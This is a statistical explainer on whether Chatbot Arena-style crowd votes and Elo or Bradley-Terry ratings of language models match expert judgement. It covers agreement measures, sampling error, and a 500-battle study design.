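# Do arena battles and Elo ratings of language models agree with expert judgement in professional fields?

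## How arena ratings are computed and what counts as an expert judgement

An arena is a platform that ranks language models by collecting votes on pairs of their answers. A voter reads two answers to the same request without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into one rating per language model, on a scale borrowed from chess. AI companies cite these ratings, and buyers use them to choose models, but most voters have no known qualification in the subject of the question. A hospital or law firm that consults a leaderboard therefore needs to know whether the same model would win if clinicians or lawyers did the judging.

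### One battle

A battle is one comparison of two models' answers, from a user's request to the user's verdict. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. One answer is short and warns that the combination can harm the kidneys. The other is longer and friendlier but omits the warning. The user can ask follow-up questions before choosing an answer, calling a tie or rejecting both answers as bad. The models' names appear only after this verdict, according to Arena's *How It Works* page. Votes cast after seeing the names do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

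Arena does not check whether voters know the field they are judging, such as pharmacology. It is open to everyone, from students and enthusiasts to researchers and developers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models. Some voters are no doubt pharmacists, but the public voting data do not identify them. Here, a lay voter means anyone with no known qualification in the field.

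The platform in this example is Chatbot Arena, which the research organisation LMSYS opened in April 2023. LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine open-source models using 4,700 votes from one week. The project became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and took the name Arena in January 2026. By June 2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across all its leaderboards, which also cover images, video and web development. The text leaderboard had 9,191,536 votes and 422 models on 18 November (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1,526, five points ahead of the next model, and the fifteenth-placed model scored 1,491.

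### From votes to ratings

A score of 1,526 means nothing on its own. Adding 500 to every model's score would change no prediction, because only the differences carry information. In the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, a model with rating R_A expects to beat a model with rating R_B with probability

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings each have an expected win rate of 50%. With a gap of 100 points, the higher-rated model's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. With a gap of 400 points, its odds of winning are ten to one. On the text leaderboard, the first-place model leads second place by five points and fifteenth place by 35, which gives it expected win rates of 50.7% and about 55% against them.

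After each battle the rating moves by

R' = R + K(S − E),

where S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, and K sets the size of the step. Take two models at 1000 and K = 4. Each expects half a point, so the winner moves to 1000 + 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 1002 and the loser to 998. Surprises count for more. A model at 1100 gains 1.4 points for beating one at 1000 and drops 2.6 for losing to it. LMSYS picked Elo because a newcomer needs relatively few battles to find its place, and because the method yields a single order even when many pairs of models have never met.

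Updating Elo ratings after every battle makes them depend on the order of the battles. If K = 32 and two equally rated models win one battle each against each other, the winner of the later battle finishes about three points ahead. This suits chess, where players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more. Most language models stay fixed once released, and the platform has the complete record of battles, so there is no reason to favour recent battles. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 gives both of these reasons for dropping sequential Elo. The team had seen the ratings swing considerably, and had tried tuning K and averaging over 1,000 random orderings of the battles before replacing the method.

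The replacement was the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It uses the same curve as Elo, usually written with natural exponentials: the probability that model m beats model m' is 1/(1 + e^(ξ_m' − ξ_m)), where ξ is a model's strength. Multiplying ξ by about 174 puts it on the Elo scale, which is why people still speak of "Elo ratings". Unlike Elo, the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to all battles at once, ignoring their order, by finding the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. If A has beaten B in 64 of 100 battles and no other model has played, the best fit puts A 100 points ahead. Because the platform pairs models of similar strength more often, Chiang and colleagues gave each vote a weight that offsets the uneven pairing.

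With more than two models, the fit relies on the strong assumption that a single rating per model can predict the win rate in every pairing. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the ratings imply that A beats C 76% of the time, whatever the questions are about. A model that drafts excellent contracts but poor verse still gets one rating, averaged over whatever mix of requests the voters bring. LMSYS had a similar problem when it separated two releases of GPT-4 that it had previously rated as one. The March 2023 release came out 49 points above the June release, and LMSYS could not say whether users really preferred it or whether the voters and their questions had changed in between.

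Arena still uses the Bradley-Terry model but has added to it. Extra terms provide style control, which separates the effect of length and formatting on votes from the strength of the language model. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the platform converts into battles partway through. The fit now corrects for two biases in those votes, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the earlier turns. Since November 2025 Arena has also published a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the language model's best and worst possible ranks. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, and the worst is calculated in the same way.

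Ties and "both are bad" votes are common, and they fit awkwardly into ratings computed from wins and losses. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million Chatbot Arena battles from May 2023 to August 2024 and found 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad", so more than a third of the votes named no winner. A tie usually counts as half a win and half a loss for each model, a convention LMSYS adopted along with Bradley-Terry. Researchers differ more in how they handle "both are bad" votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves them out, while the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* dataset codes them as 0, the same as a loss.

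Counting a tie as half a win for each model assumes that the two are equally good, and researchers disagree about that. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that rating systems predicted battles 0.5% to 3% better, in relative terms, when they ignored draws. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy questions, but hardly more likely between closely rated models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports instead that models tied more often when the margin between them was small, with a correlation of −0.575 between margin and tie rate. The two papers may define ties differently. Draws made up 30–40% of the battles in Tang and colleagues' data, which suggests that they counted "both are bad" votes as draws. The dispute matters little for the order of the models, since Chen and colleagues dropped every tie and obtained ratings that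 correlated at .999 with their main ones. It matters more for the gaps between ratings, which shrink when ties count.

The "both are bad" votes point to a more serious problem for professional use, which is that ratings are relative. A model's rating rises just as much when it wins with a slightly less dangerous answer as when it wins with a good one. The average rating of the models in battle on Chatbot Arena rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, yet Chen and colleagues found that voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). They attribute this to voters' standards rising as the models improved. A clinician therefore cannot judge from a leaderboard position whether the top model is good enough to use.

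### Forms of expert judgement

Researchers have collected experts' opinions of language models in four ways, which do not yield the same kind of evidence.

Experts can vote in their own battles. For example, a lawyer can enter a question from practice and pick the better answer. The question is realistic and the voter's qualification is known. But no lay voter has judged the same two answers, so expert and lay opinion can be compared only by comparing ratings.

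In a re-judgement, an expert judges a battle that somebody else has already decided, without seeing the first verdict. Researchers can then count how often the two verdicts match, as Chiang and colleagues did with a sample of Chatbot Arena's own votes. The weakness is that the expert did not write the question and has to guess what the person asking it wanted.

An absolute score rates one answer at a time, for instance from 1 to 5 for accuracy. Unlike a battle, it can show that both answers deserve a 2, but graders have to share a standard and keep it constant over time. Chiang and colleagues chose battles for Chatbot Arena because they doubted that a large crowd could grade consistently. Chen and colleagues found that, for pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in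 2024. Trained graders with written instructions may well shift their standards less than these arena users did, but scores from panels a year apart are still hard to compare.

For a rubric grade, experts list in advance the criteria a good answer must meet, and the grade is the share of those criteria met, often weighted. A rubric for the ibuprofen question would include the kidney warning, so the friendlier answer would lose marks for omitting it, however well it read. Someone other than the experts, or another language model, may do the marking. An answer gets no credit for strengths that the rubric's writers did not foresee.

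Studies and leaderboards also use the word "expert" in different senses. In the check by Chiang and colleagues, the experts were graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, who judged answers to whatever users had asked. In medical evaluations they may be licensed clinicians judging answers in their own specialty. The "Expert" leaderboard that Arena introduced in November 2025 selects the 5.5% of prompts that look most demanding and counts the votes of whoever wrote them, without choosing voters for their expertise. High agreement with one of these groups is weak evidence of agreement with the others.

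### Agreement on battles and agreement on rankings

Arenas can agree with experts in two ways. Battle-level agreement is how often two judges pick the same winner in the same battle. Ranking-level agreement is how closely two groups' votes or scores put the models in the same order. Either can be high while the other is low. Suppose, for example, that experts and lay voters both judge 100 battles between models A and B and another 100 between models C and D, with no ties, and that we treat the experts' verdicts as correct.

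| | A against B | C against D |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' verdicts | A wins 70, B wins 30 | C wins 52, D wins 48 |
| Battles where lay voters pick the experts' winner | 70 | 90 |
| Lay voters' verdicts | A wins 58, B wins 42 | D wins 58, C wins 42 |
| Rating gap from lay votes | A ahead by 56 | D ahead by 56 |
| Rating gap from experts' votes | A ahead by 147 | C ahead by 14 |

Suppose experts prefer model A to model B in 70 of 100 battles, and lay voters miss the experts' choice 30% of the time, at random, whichever model the experts preferred. A then wins 49 of the 70 battles it should win and 9 of the 30 it should lose, for a total of 58. Its lead shrinks from 40 battles to 16, but it still ranks above B. In general, if lay voters match the experts with probability a and the experts prefer A with probability p, then A's share of the lay votes exceeds one half by (2a − 1)(p − ½). As long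 as errors are random and a is above one half, lay votes will rank the two models in the same order as the experts, given enough votes.

Between C and D the lay voters are much better judges, matching the experts nine times in ten. But all their errors favor D, perhaps because D writes longer answers and length impresses them. They give D ten battles that C should have won, which reverses the order of the two models. More votes would only increase confidence in the wrong order. Readers of the leaderboard could not tell the two cases apart, because both show a lead of 56 points.

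Real arena votes are noisy in roughly the way assumed in the A and B column. When Chen and colleagues took pairs of models rated at least 20 points apart, the higher-rated model won only 66.7% of the decisive votes. Many of the remaining votes were presumably correct, since a weaker model sometimes writes the better answer. A ranking can therefore be stable even when individual votes look erratic, and a modest rate of agreement with experts on individual battles does not by itself discredit a leaderboard.

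A bias that voters share matters most near the top of the leaderboard. Almost any panel, expert or lay, would rank Gemini 4 Carbon above the 2023 models at the bottom of the text leaderboard, so expert and lay rankings of all 422 models should match well. But people choosing a model for clinical or legal work usually compare the top ten or fifteen, where the gaps are a few points. If two models are five points apart, a bias that moved one vote in a hundred from the leader to the runner-up would reverse their order.

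## Measuring agreement when there are only a few hundred battles

Arena's text leaderboard is based on more than nine million votes. Expert time is expensive, so a study that compares clinicians or lawyers with the crowd may have only a few hundred battles. That is enough to measure how often the two groups pick the same winner to within about five percentage points, but not enough to rank closely matched models.

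### Agreement on single battles

Suppose a clinician and a lay voter judge the same 100 battles between models A and B, and either may call a tie.

| | Lay voter picks A | Lay voter calls a tie | Lay voter picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician picks A | 32 | 5 | 9 | 46 |
| Clinician calls a tie | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Clinician picks B | 9 | 5 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 47 | 16 | 37 | 100 |

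Raw agreement is the share of battles in which the two verdicts match, here 32 + 6 + 22 = 60%. Some of those matches are luck. If the clinician and the lay voter had voted at random but kept their totals, they would have matched in 0.46 × 0.47 + 0.18 × 0.16 + 0.36 × 0.37 = 37.8% of battles. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the judges fill:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.600 − 0.378) / (1 − 0.378) = 0.36.

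If the analyst drops every battle that either judge called a tie, 72 remain, and the judges agree in 54 of them, so raw agreement is now 75% and kappa is 0.49. A third convention gives half credit when one judge calls a tie and the other picks a winner, which yields 71%. Two papers could therefore report 60% and 75% agreement from the same votes.

Gaps in real data are about as large. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for redrawing scientific figures, compared an automated judge with human annotators. They agreed in 72.4% of the comparisons where the human picked a winner, but in 51% to 53% when ties counted as a third verdict. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed 10,461 comparisons that two crowdworkers and two screened experts had each judged. Experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons, depending on the rule used to settle a group's verdict when its two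 members disagreed.

Much of the disagreement over ties comes from how readily people call them. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one annotator called a tie while the other picked an answer. When both annotators picked an answer, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.83. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that some expert judges of aesthetic quality never called a tie, while others did so in up to 25.7% of comparisons. A clinician and a lay voter may therefore appear to disagree only because one of them is less willing to call a tie.

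One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. If A is so strong that both judges pick it in 90% of battles, they would match 82% of the time by chance, and raw agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. If the same verdicts are recorded as "left answer" or "right answer" on a platform that shuffles the sides, chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.80. Kappa by model measures whether the judges agree about which battles A loses, while kappa by side also counts their agreement that A is usually better. When both judges put every item in the same category, they agree perfectly but kappa is undefined. This happened with two annotators who labelled 400 items in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on how models use remembered preferences.

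Kappa compares two judges who have both judged every battle. Panels of professionals rarely meet that condition, but Krippendorff's alpha allows for any number of judges and for missing verdicts. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled among the battles. For the table above it is 0.36, the same as kappa. Alpha can also count some disagreements more heavily than others, so a reader needs to know which weighting the analyst chose. If opposite winners count four times as heavily as a tie against a win, alpha for the same table is 0.43.

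All of these figures carry sampling error. If two judges agree in 75% of 150 battles, the 95% Wilson interval for their true rate of agreement runs from about 68% to 81%. This interval contains every true rate that would make the observed one unsurprising. The more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is less accurate in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that the familiar formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 observations. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. The problem is most obvious in specialties with few battles. If a cardiologist and the crowd agree in ten battles out of ten, the familiar formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

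### Allowing for disagreement among experts

Experts do not always agree with each other, so a crowd's 75% agreement with them should not be judged against 100%. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) recounts that each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each had accepted a quarter of its papers, they would have agreed on 75% of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones, with a kappa of 0.33. A crowd that agreed with one such committee on 75% of papers would be doing as well as a second committee.

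A simple statistical model can correct for judges' errors. It assumes that each battle has a correct winner, the one a large panel of experts would settle on, and that each judge errs independently and without favouring either language model. The lead between two judges, or between a judge and the panel's consensus, is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement, so 80% agreement is a lead of 0.60. Under these assumptions, the lead between two judges is the product of their leads with the consensus.

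If experts agree with each other 80% of the time and with the crowd 75% of the time, the lead between two experts is 0.60 and the lead between the crowd and an expert is 0.50. Each expert's lead over the consensus is then √0.60 = 0.775, so each expert matches the consensus about 89% of the time. The crowd's lead over the consensus is 0.50/0.775 = 0.645, so the crowd matches it about 82% of the time, seven points less than a single expert. Even a judge who always matched the consensus would agree with a single expert in only 89% of battles.

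The accuracy of the correction depends on the figure for expert-expert agreement, which studies often estimate from a small subset of battles. If the 80% came from 50 battles, its 95% interval is 67% to 89%. The crowd's corrected agreement is 93% if experts agree 67% of the time and 78% if they agree 89% of the time, before allowing for any uncertainty in the 75%.

Comparisons with a panel's majority need similar care because its members' errors partly cancel. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), an automated judge had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.58 with each of four human annotators and 0.73 with their majority. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.53. Most of the difference between 0.73 and 0.53 arises because the majority's labels are less noisy than one annotator's, so it doesn't show that the judge is much better than a human.

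The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is a strong assumption. Suppose that in 20% of battles the worse answer is long and confident, and everyone prefers it, including the experts. Because they all agree, the formula counts their votes as correct. The observed figures of 80% and 75% would then fit experts who are right 68% of the time and a crowd that is right 61% of the time. If instead the experts share a mistaken convention that lay voters do not know, the formula counts some of the crowd's correct votes as errors. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they test a diagnostic scale against doctors' opinions. *Evaluation of the accuracy of diagnostic scales* explains that independent errors in the reference make a test look worse than it is, while dependent errors can bias the result in either direction.

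Two groups may also be judging by different standards. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, analysed 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. Both panels were consistent within themselves, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83 for their average ratings, but the correlation between them was only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the quality rated. Correcting for noise would barely raise these correlations, because the averages were already reliable. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that had summarised it. The experts, unlike the crowdworkers, saw one another's scores before a second round of rating, and their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Agreement measured after experts have seen one another's scores is therefore a poor benchmark for people voting alone.

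A second lay verdict on some battles helps to separate noise from a difference in standards. Under the independent-error model, the lay-expert lead squared should equal the lay-lay lead times the expert-expert lead. In the example above, this holds if two lay voters agree about 71% of the time. If they agree 80% of the time, as often as the experts do, then lay voters and experts should also agree 80% of the time. Observing only 75% would suggest that lay voters share a standard the experts do not hold, though it would not show which group is right.

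### Agreement between rankings

Most comparisons of rankings use Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. For m models without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, so one large difference lowers rho more than several small ones of the same total size. If the crowd ranked the experts' favourite of ten models last and kept the other nine in the same order, tau would be 0.60 and rho 0.45.

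Ten models make 45 pairs, and two unrelated rankings would agree on about half of them. For tau to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, the rankings must agree on at least 34 pairs, which gives a tau of 0.51. The equivalent threshold for rho is about 0.65. With six models, tau must reach 0.87, which allows only one pair to be out of order. With four models, even identical rankings are not significant, because two random rankings match or exactly reverse each other one time in twelve. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks. It uses fifteen, and even then puts the standard error of a rank correlation near zero at about 0.27.

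Passing this test proves little. In the ten-model example, a tau of 0.60 is significant even though the crowd ranked the experts' favourite last. Adding weak models makes significance even easier to reach. Suppose there are five strong models and five plainly worse ones, and that within each group the crowd agrees with the experts on only 5 of the 10 pairs, which is no better than chance. Both rankings put every strong model above every weak one, so they agree on all 25 pairs that cross the groups. In total they agree on 35 of the 45 pairs, which gives a significant tau of 0.56, although the crowd's votes would not help anyone choose among the strong models. In machine translation, *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that outlying systems could produce a high correlation between automatic scores and human ratings even when there was none among the other systems, and recommended recomputing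 the correlation without the outliers.

Even a perfect rank correlation can be fragile. Experts and crowdworkers put the six models in Jha's data in the same order, a tau of 1.00. But the differences between the two groups' win rates for each model had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, and the order stayed the same mainly because most of the models were further apart than that. When the comparisons were resampled, at least one model was out of place 28% of the time. Jha calculates that the chance would be 86% with ten models spread over the same range, and 99.97% with twenty. Requiring every model to keep its place is a demanding criterion, since a single swap between neighbours in a ranking of twenty only lowers tau to 0.99.

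### The precision of a rating gap

Ratings carry more information than ranks, because they show whether first and second place are 5 points apart or 100. Their precision follows from that of a win rate. If A wins a share p of n decisive battles against B, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.5/√n for evenly matched models. The Elo gap is 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). Near p = ½ this curve rises by about 695 points per unit of p, or 7 points for each percentage point of win rate. Multiplying the two gives

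standard error of the gap ≈ 695 × 0.5/√n ≈ 347/√n.

After 100 battles between two models, the standard error of the Elo gap between them is 35 points, and the 95% interval is about ±68. When a study spreads N battles evenly over m similar models, each battle adds a little information about the gap between every pair, and the standard error of each gap becomes 347 × √((m − 1)/N). With ten models and 500 battles, it is 47 points. These formulas assume independent votes, which matters when interpreting the intervals published by MedArena, an arena for clinicians.

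Halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of battles needed to detect it. Telling a true win rate of 55% from 50% takes about 780 decisive battles, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The first-placed model on Arena's text leaderboard has an expected win rate of 55% against the fifteenth. Confirming its lead of five rating points over the second-placed model would take about 38,000 battles. Detecting a 60% win rate takes only about 190 battles, and 65% about 85, so a small expert panel can confirm a large difference.

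When ratings are this close, very few votes can change the ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) searched a set of Chatbot Arena votes for the most influential ones and found that removing two, or 0.003% of the total, changed the top-ranked model. In both of those votes, a much weaker model had beaten a version of GPT-4. In a study of 500 battles, one expert's mistaken vote has far more influence than it would in a set that large.

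Studies need fewer battles if experts and lay voters judge the same answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two language models by the difference between their scores on each question, because hard questions tend to be hard for both models and taking the difference cancels that shared variation. The same reasoning applies to two groups of voters. If each group judges its own n battles, the difference between their win rates for a model has a variance of about 0.5/n. If both groups judge the same n battles and agree on 75% of them, the variance is 0.25/n, so half as many battles give the same precision.

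### Resampling by question and by voter

Many arenas use the bootstrap to put an interval around a rating. An analyst draws a new set of battles at random from the real ones, with replacement, refits the ratings, and repeats this many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, uses 1,000 samples. LMArena has replaced the bootstrap with a formula, partly for speed.

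Twenty votes from one cardiologist who dislikes bullet points carry less information about cardiologists than one vote from each of twenty cardiologists. Resampling battles one at a time treats every vote as independent, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Survey statisticians measure the lost information with the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person. If 25 clinicians cast 20 votes each and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. Their 500 votes then carry about as much information as 256 independent ones, and the intervals should be about 40% wider.

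The remedy is to resample the unit that the votes share. If that unit is the question, this means drawing whole questions and keeping every battle on each one. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, had 1,200 comparisons from 200 research contexts. Drawing contexts rather than comparisons widened its rating intervals by 11% to 27%, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.05 to 0.12. Miller found a much larger effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the standard error was three times the naive one.

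Resampling by voter works the same way. When each professional brings their own questions, resampling whole voters accounts for both, because each voter's questions are drawn with them. When several people judge the same battles, votes can be similar because they share a question or a voter, so an analyst has to resample both. Some public data can't be resampled by voter. The Arena votes used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, for example, don't include voter identities, although one person may have cast many of them.

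Resampling also fails when there are too few people or questions to draw from. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on 100 maths problems generated from only ten templates. The 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. The same method reached 53% with coding tasks from two software repositories, and 0% with tasks from one. Estimating ρ beforehand from other data and widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. A study with five specialists casting 100 votes each would have the same problem. Collecting the same 500 votes from fifty specialists, ten each, would avoid most of it.

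### Tests of the rating model

The calculations for ratings rest on the Bradley-Terry assumption of one number per model, which several teams have tested.

*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an early test of the older, sequential Elo ratings, simulated 1,000 battles between two models and then shuffled the order of the results. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. With win rates near 50%, a single ordering could leave the worse model ahead, and the ratings settled only after averaging over 100 or more orderings. The paper also simulated three models where A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. With a small step size of K = 1, B finished below C even after averaging over 100 orderings, because B had lost points to A and C had not played A. Bradley-Terry ratings do not depend on order, but they cannot make up for a shortage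 of votes. If the better model's true win rate is 51%, the worse one will still win most of 1,000 battles about a quarter of the time.

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis and Chatbot Arena. If the model is correct, extra information from one part of the data should not improve predictions in the rest. It improved them in all eight, and for Chatbot Arena the odds of this happening by chance were about one in a thousand. Yet Elo predicted the next Chatbot Arena vote slightly better than a method that tracked every pairing separately. They attribute this to the fact that a simple model with the wrong form can beat a flexible one that has too little data to learn from. This favours Bradley-Terry for small expert studies. With ten models, Bradley-Terry estimates nine rating gaps, while tracking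 every pairing means estimating 45 win rates. A study with 500 battles has only about 11 votes for each pairing.

Ties are another weak point. Tang, Zhang and colleagues found that ratings predict better when they aren't updated after draws. Leaving out the same number of updates at random brought no improvement, so the draws themselves were making the ratings less accurate. Draws were also 1.35 times as likely on the most objective questions, where two competent models tend to give the same answer. In a professional field, a tie may therefore reflect the question more than the models. Dropping ties from an agreement study leaves a harder and more subjective set of questions than the professionals asked, so a study should report how many ties it dropped and on which questions.

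The most direct test of the one-score assumption is *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers suspected that the assumption would fail for closely related models. Two versions of one model give similar answers, so voters compare them on the few details that differ, and the better version should win more often than the ratings predict. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Across all the votes, the log-odds of winning between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the ratings predicted, compared with 1.26 times for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 times for other models from the same company. Related models also tied more often, in 43% to 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models.

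The effect was weaker in a smaller set of votes from 2025, though in the same direction, and its cause is uncertain. It could come from similar answers or from a mix of voters with different preferences. It barely changes the order of the leaderboard, since the ranking Bakshi and colleagues produced after correcting for it had a correlation of 0.9999 with the old one. But it does matter to a hospital deciding whether to upgrade from one version of a model to the next. In their simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within three points, while votes against other models left an error of 2.5 points however many there were.

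### A design for 500 battles

With 500 battles, what a study can find out depends mostly on the choice of models. The table assumes that battles are spread evenly over all pairs, votes are independent and there are no ties.

| Models | Battles per pair | Standard error of a rating gap | 95% margin | Tau needed to differ from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 16 points | ±30 | not applicable |
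| 4 | 83 | 27 points | ±53 | impossible |
| 6 | 33 | 35 points | ±68 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 11 | 47 points | ±91 | 0.51 |

Comparing ten models would make tau more informative, but with only a few hundred battles the ratings would be so noisy that adjacent models would swap ranks by chance. Six is a reasonable compromise for a study of whether a crowd can replace experts. They should be models that a buyer in the field would consider, from different developers and within about 100 points of each other on the public leaderboard. Adding an old, weak model would raise the correlation without providing useful information. Each battle should use a different question from professional practice, hide the models' names and randomise which side each model appears on.

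One expert and one lay voter should judge every battle, and a second of each should judge 200 battles chosen at random beforehand. That makes 700 expert verdicts, or 20 each from 35 experts, who should not discuss the answers before voting. If the two experts agree in 80% of the 200 battles, the interval for their agreement is 74% to 85%. Counting only this source of error, the crowd's corrected agreement in the earlier example would then lie between 80% and 86%, compared with 78% to 93% from 50 battles. The second lay verdicts allow the check for a difference in standards. Voters should have separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad", because only "both good" is reassuring for clinical use.

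The main statistic should be raw agreement between expert and lay voter in battles where both pick a side. If it is 75% and there are no ties, 500 battles give an interval of 71% to 79%. Allowing for 20 verdicts per expert at a ρ of 0.05 widens this to about 70% to 80%, and ties will widen it further. The analysts should fix the following before anyone votes:

- the treatment of ties, with alpha over all verdicts as a second measure;
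- the gap between expert-expert and lay-expert agreement that would still let the crowd stand in for experts, for example five points;
- the unit of resampling, which should be the expert, and a value of ρ from a pilot in case resampling proves unreliable;
- the stopping point, so that nobody adds battles or models because of the early results.

Jha followed a rule of the last kind, which was to report tau even if it was near-perfect, rather than add models in the hope of finding a reversal.

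The study should also compare each model's win rates among experts and lay voters to show whether the crowd favours a particular model. Six models require six tests. Holm's correction keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies this correction to every comparison, not only those an author chooses to report. These tests will detect only large biases, because each model appears in about 167 battles and the difference between its two win rates therefore has a margin of about ±8 percentage points, even before any correction. Detecting shifts as small as the 1.9 points typical of Jha's data would take about 5,400 battles per model.

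A hospital that has already narrowed its choice to two models should use all 500 battles to compare them directly instead of this design, with its own clinicians asking their own questions and voting on the answers. If few battles end in ties and no clinician casts more than a handful of votes, that would detect a true win rate of about 56%, or a lead of 44 Elo points, four times out of five.

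## Experts judging battles that others have already judged

The most direct way to test a crowd's verdicts is to have experts judge the same pairs of answers that users have already voted on. Any disagreement must then come from the judges or from the conditions under which they voted. Those conditions matter a good deal, because the experts in these studies often had more time, stricter instructions or a different question to answer.

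### Chatbot Arena's check of its own votes

For their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS had experts, who were Berkeley graduate students, judge 160 battles that others had already judged. They drew the battles at random from two pairings: OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B, a small open model from Meta, and GPT-4-Turbo against OpenAI's older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students saw each question and its two answers without the models' names. Before stating a preference, they had to check the answers' factual claims with a search engine or other outside sources, which took three to five minutes per battle.

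| | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| User agrees with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| User agrees with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agree with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among users | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

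The paper doesn't make clear whether there were 160 battles in each pairing or in total. The percentages suggest 160 in each, because 83.1% is 133 battles out of 160 and doesn't match any whole number out of 80, although it could if ties counted as half. If there were 160 in each, each agreement rate has a margin of error of roughly five to seven points.

LMSYS estimated that experts agreed with each other 5 to 10 points more often than with users, and attributed most of this gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That is a fair average, but the gap differs considerably between the two pairings. In the Llama battles, the experts agreed with each other 12 to 17 points more often than with the users. In the GPT-3.5 battles, expert 2 agreed with the users more often than with the other expert. Some of the difference between the pairings may be due to chance.

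Users and experts all put GPT-4-Turbo well ahead of Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the experts gave it a larger lead. The users' win rates correspond to leads of about 254 rating points over Llama-2-13B and 203 over GPT-3.5-Turbo, while the experts' correspond to 329–370 and 269–370. Random errors by the users would make their lead smaller in this way.

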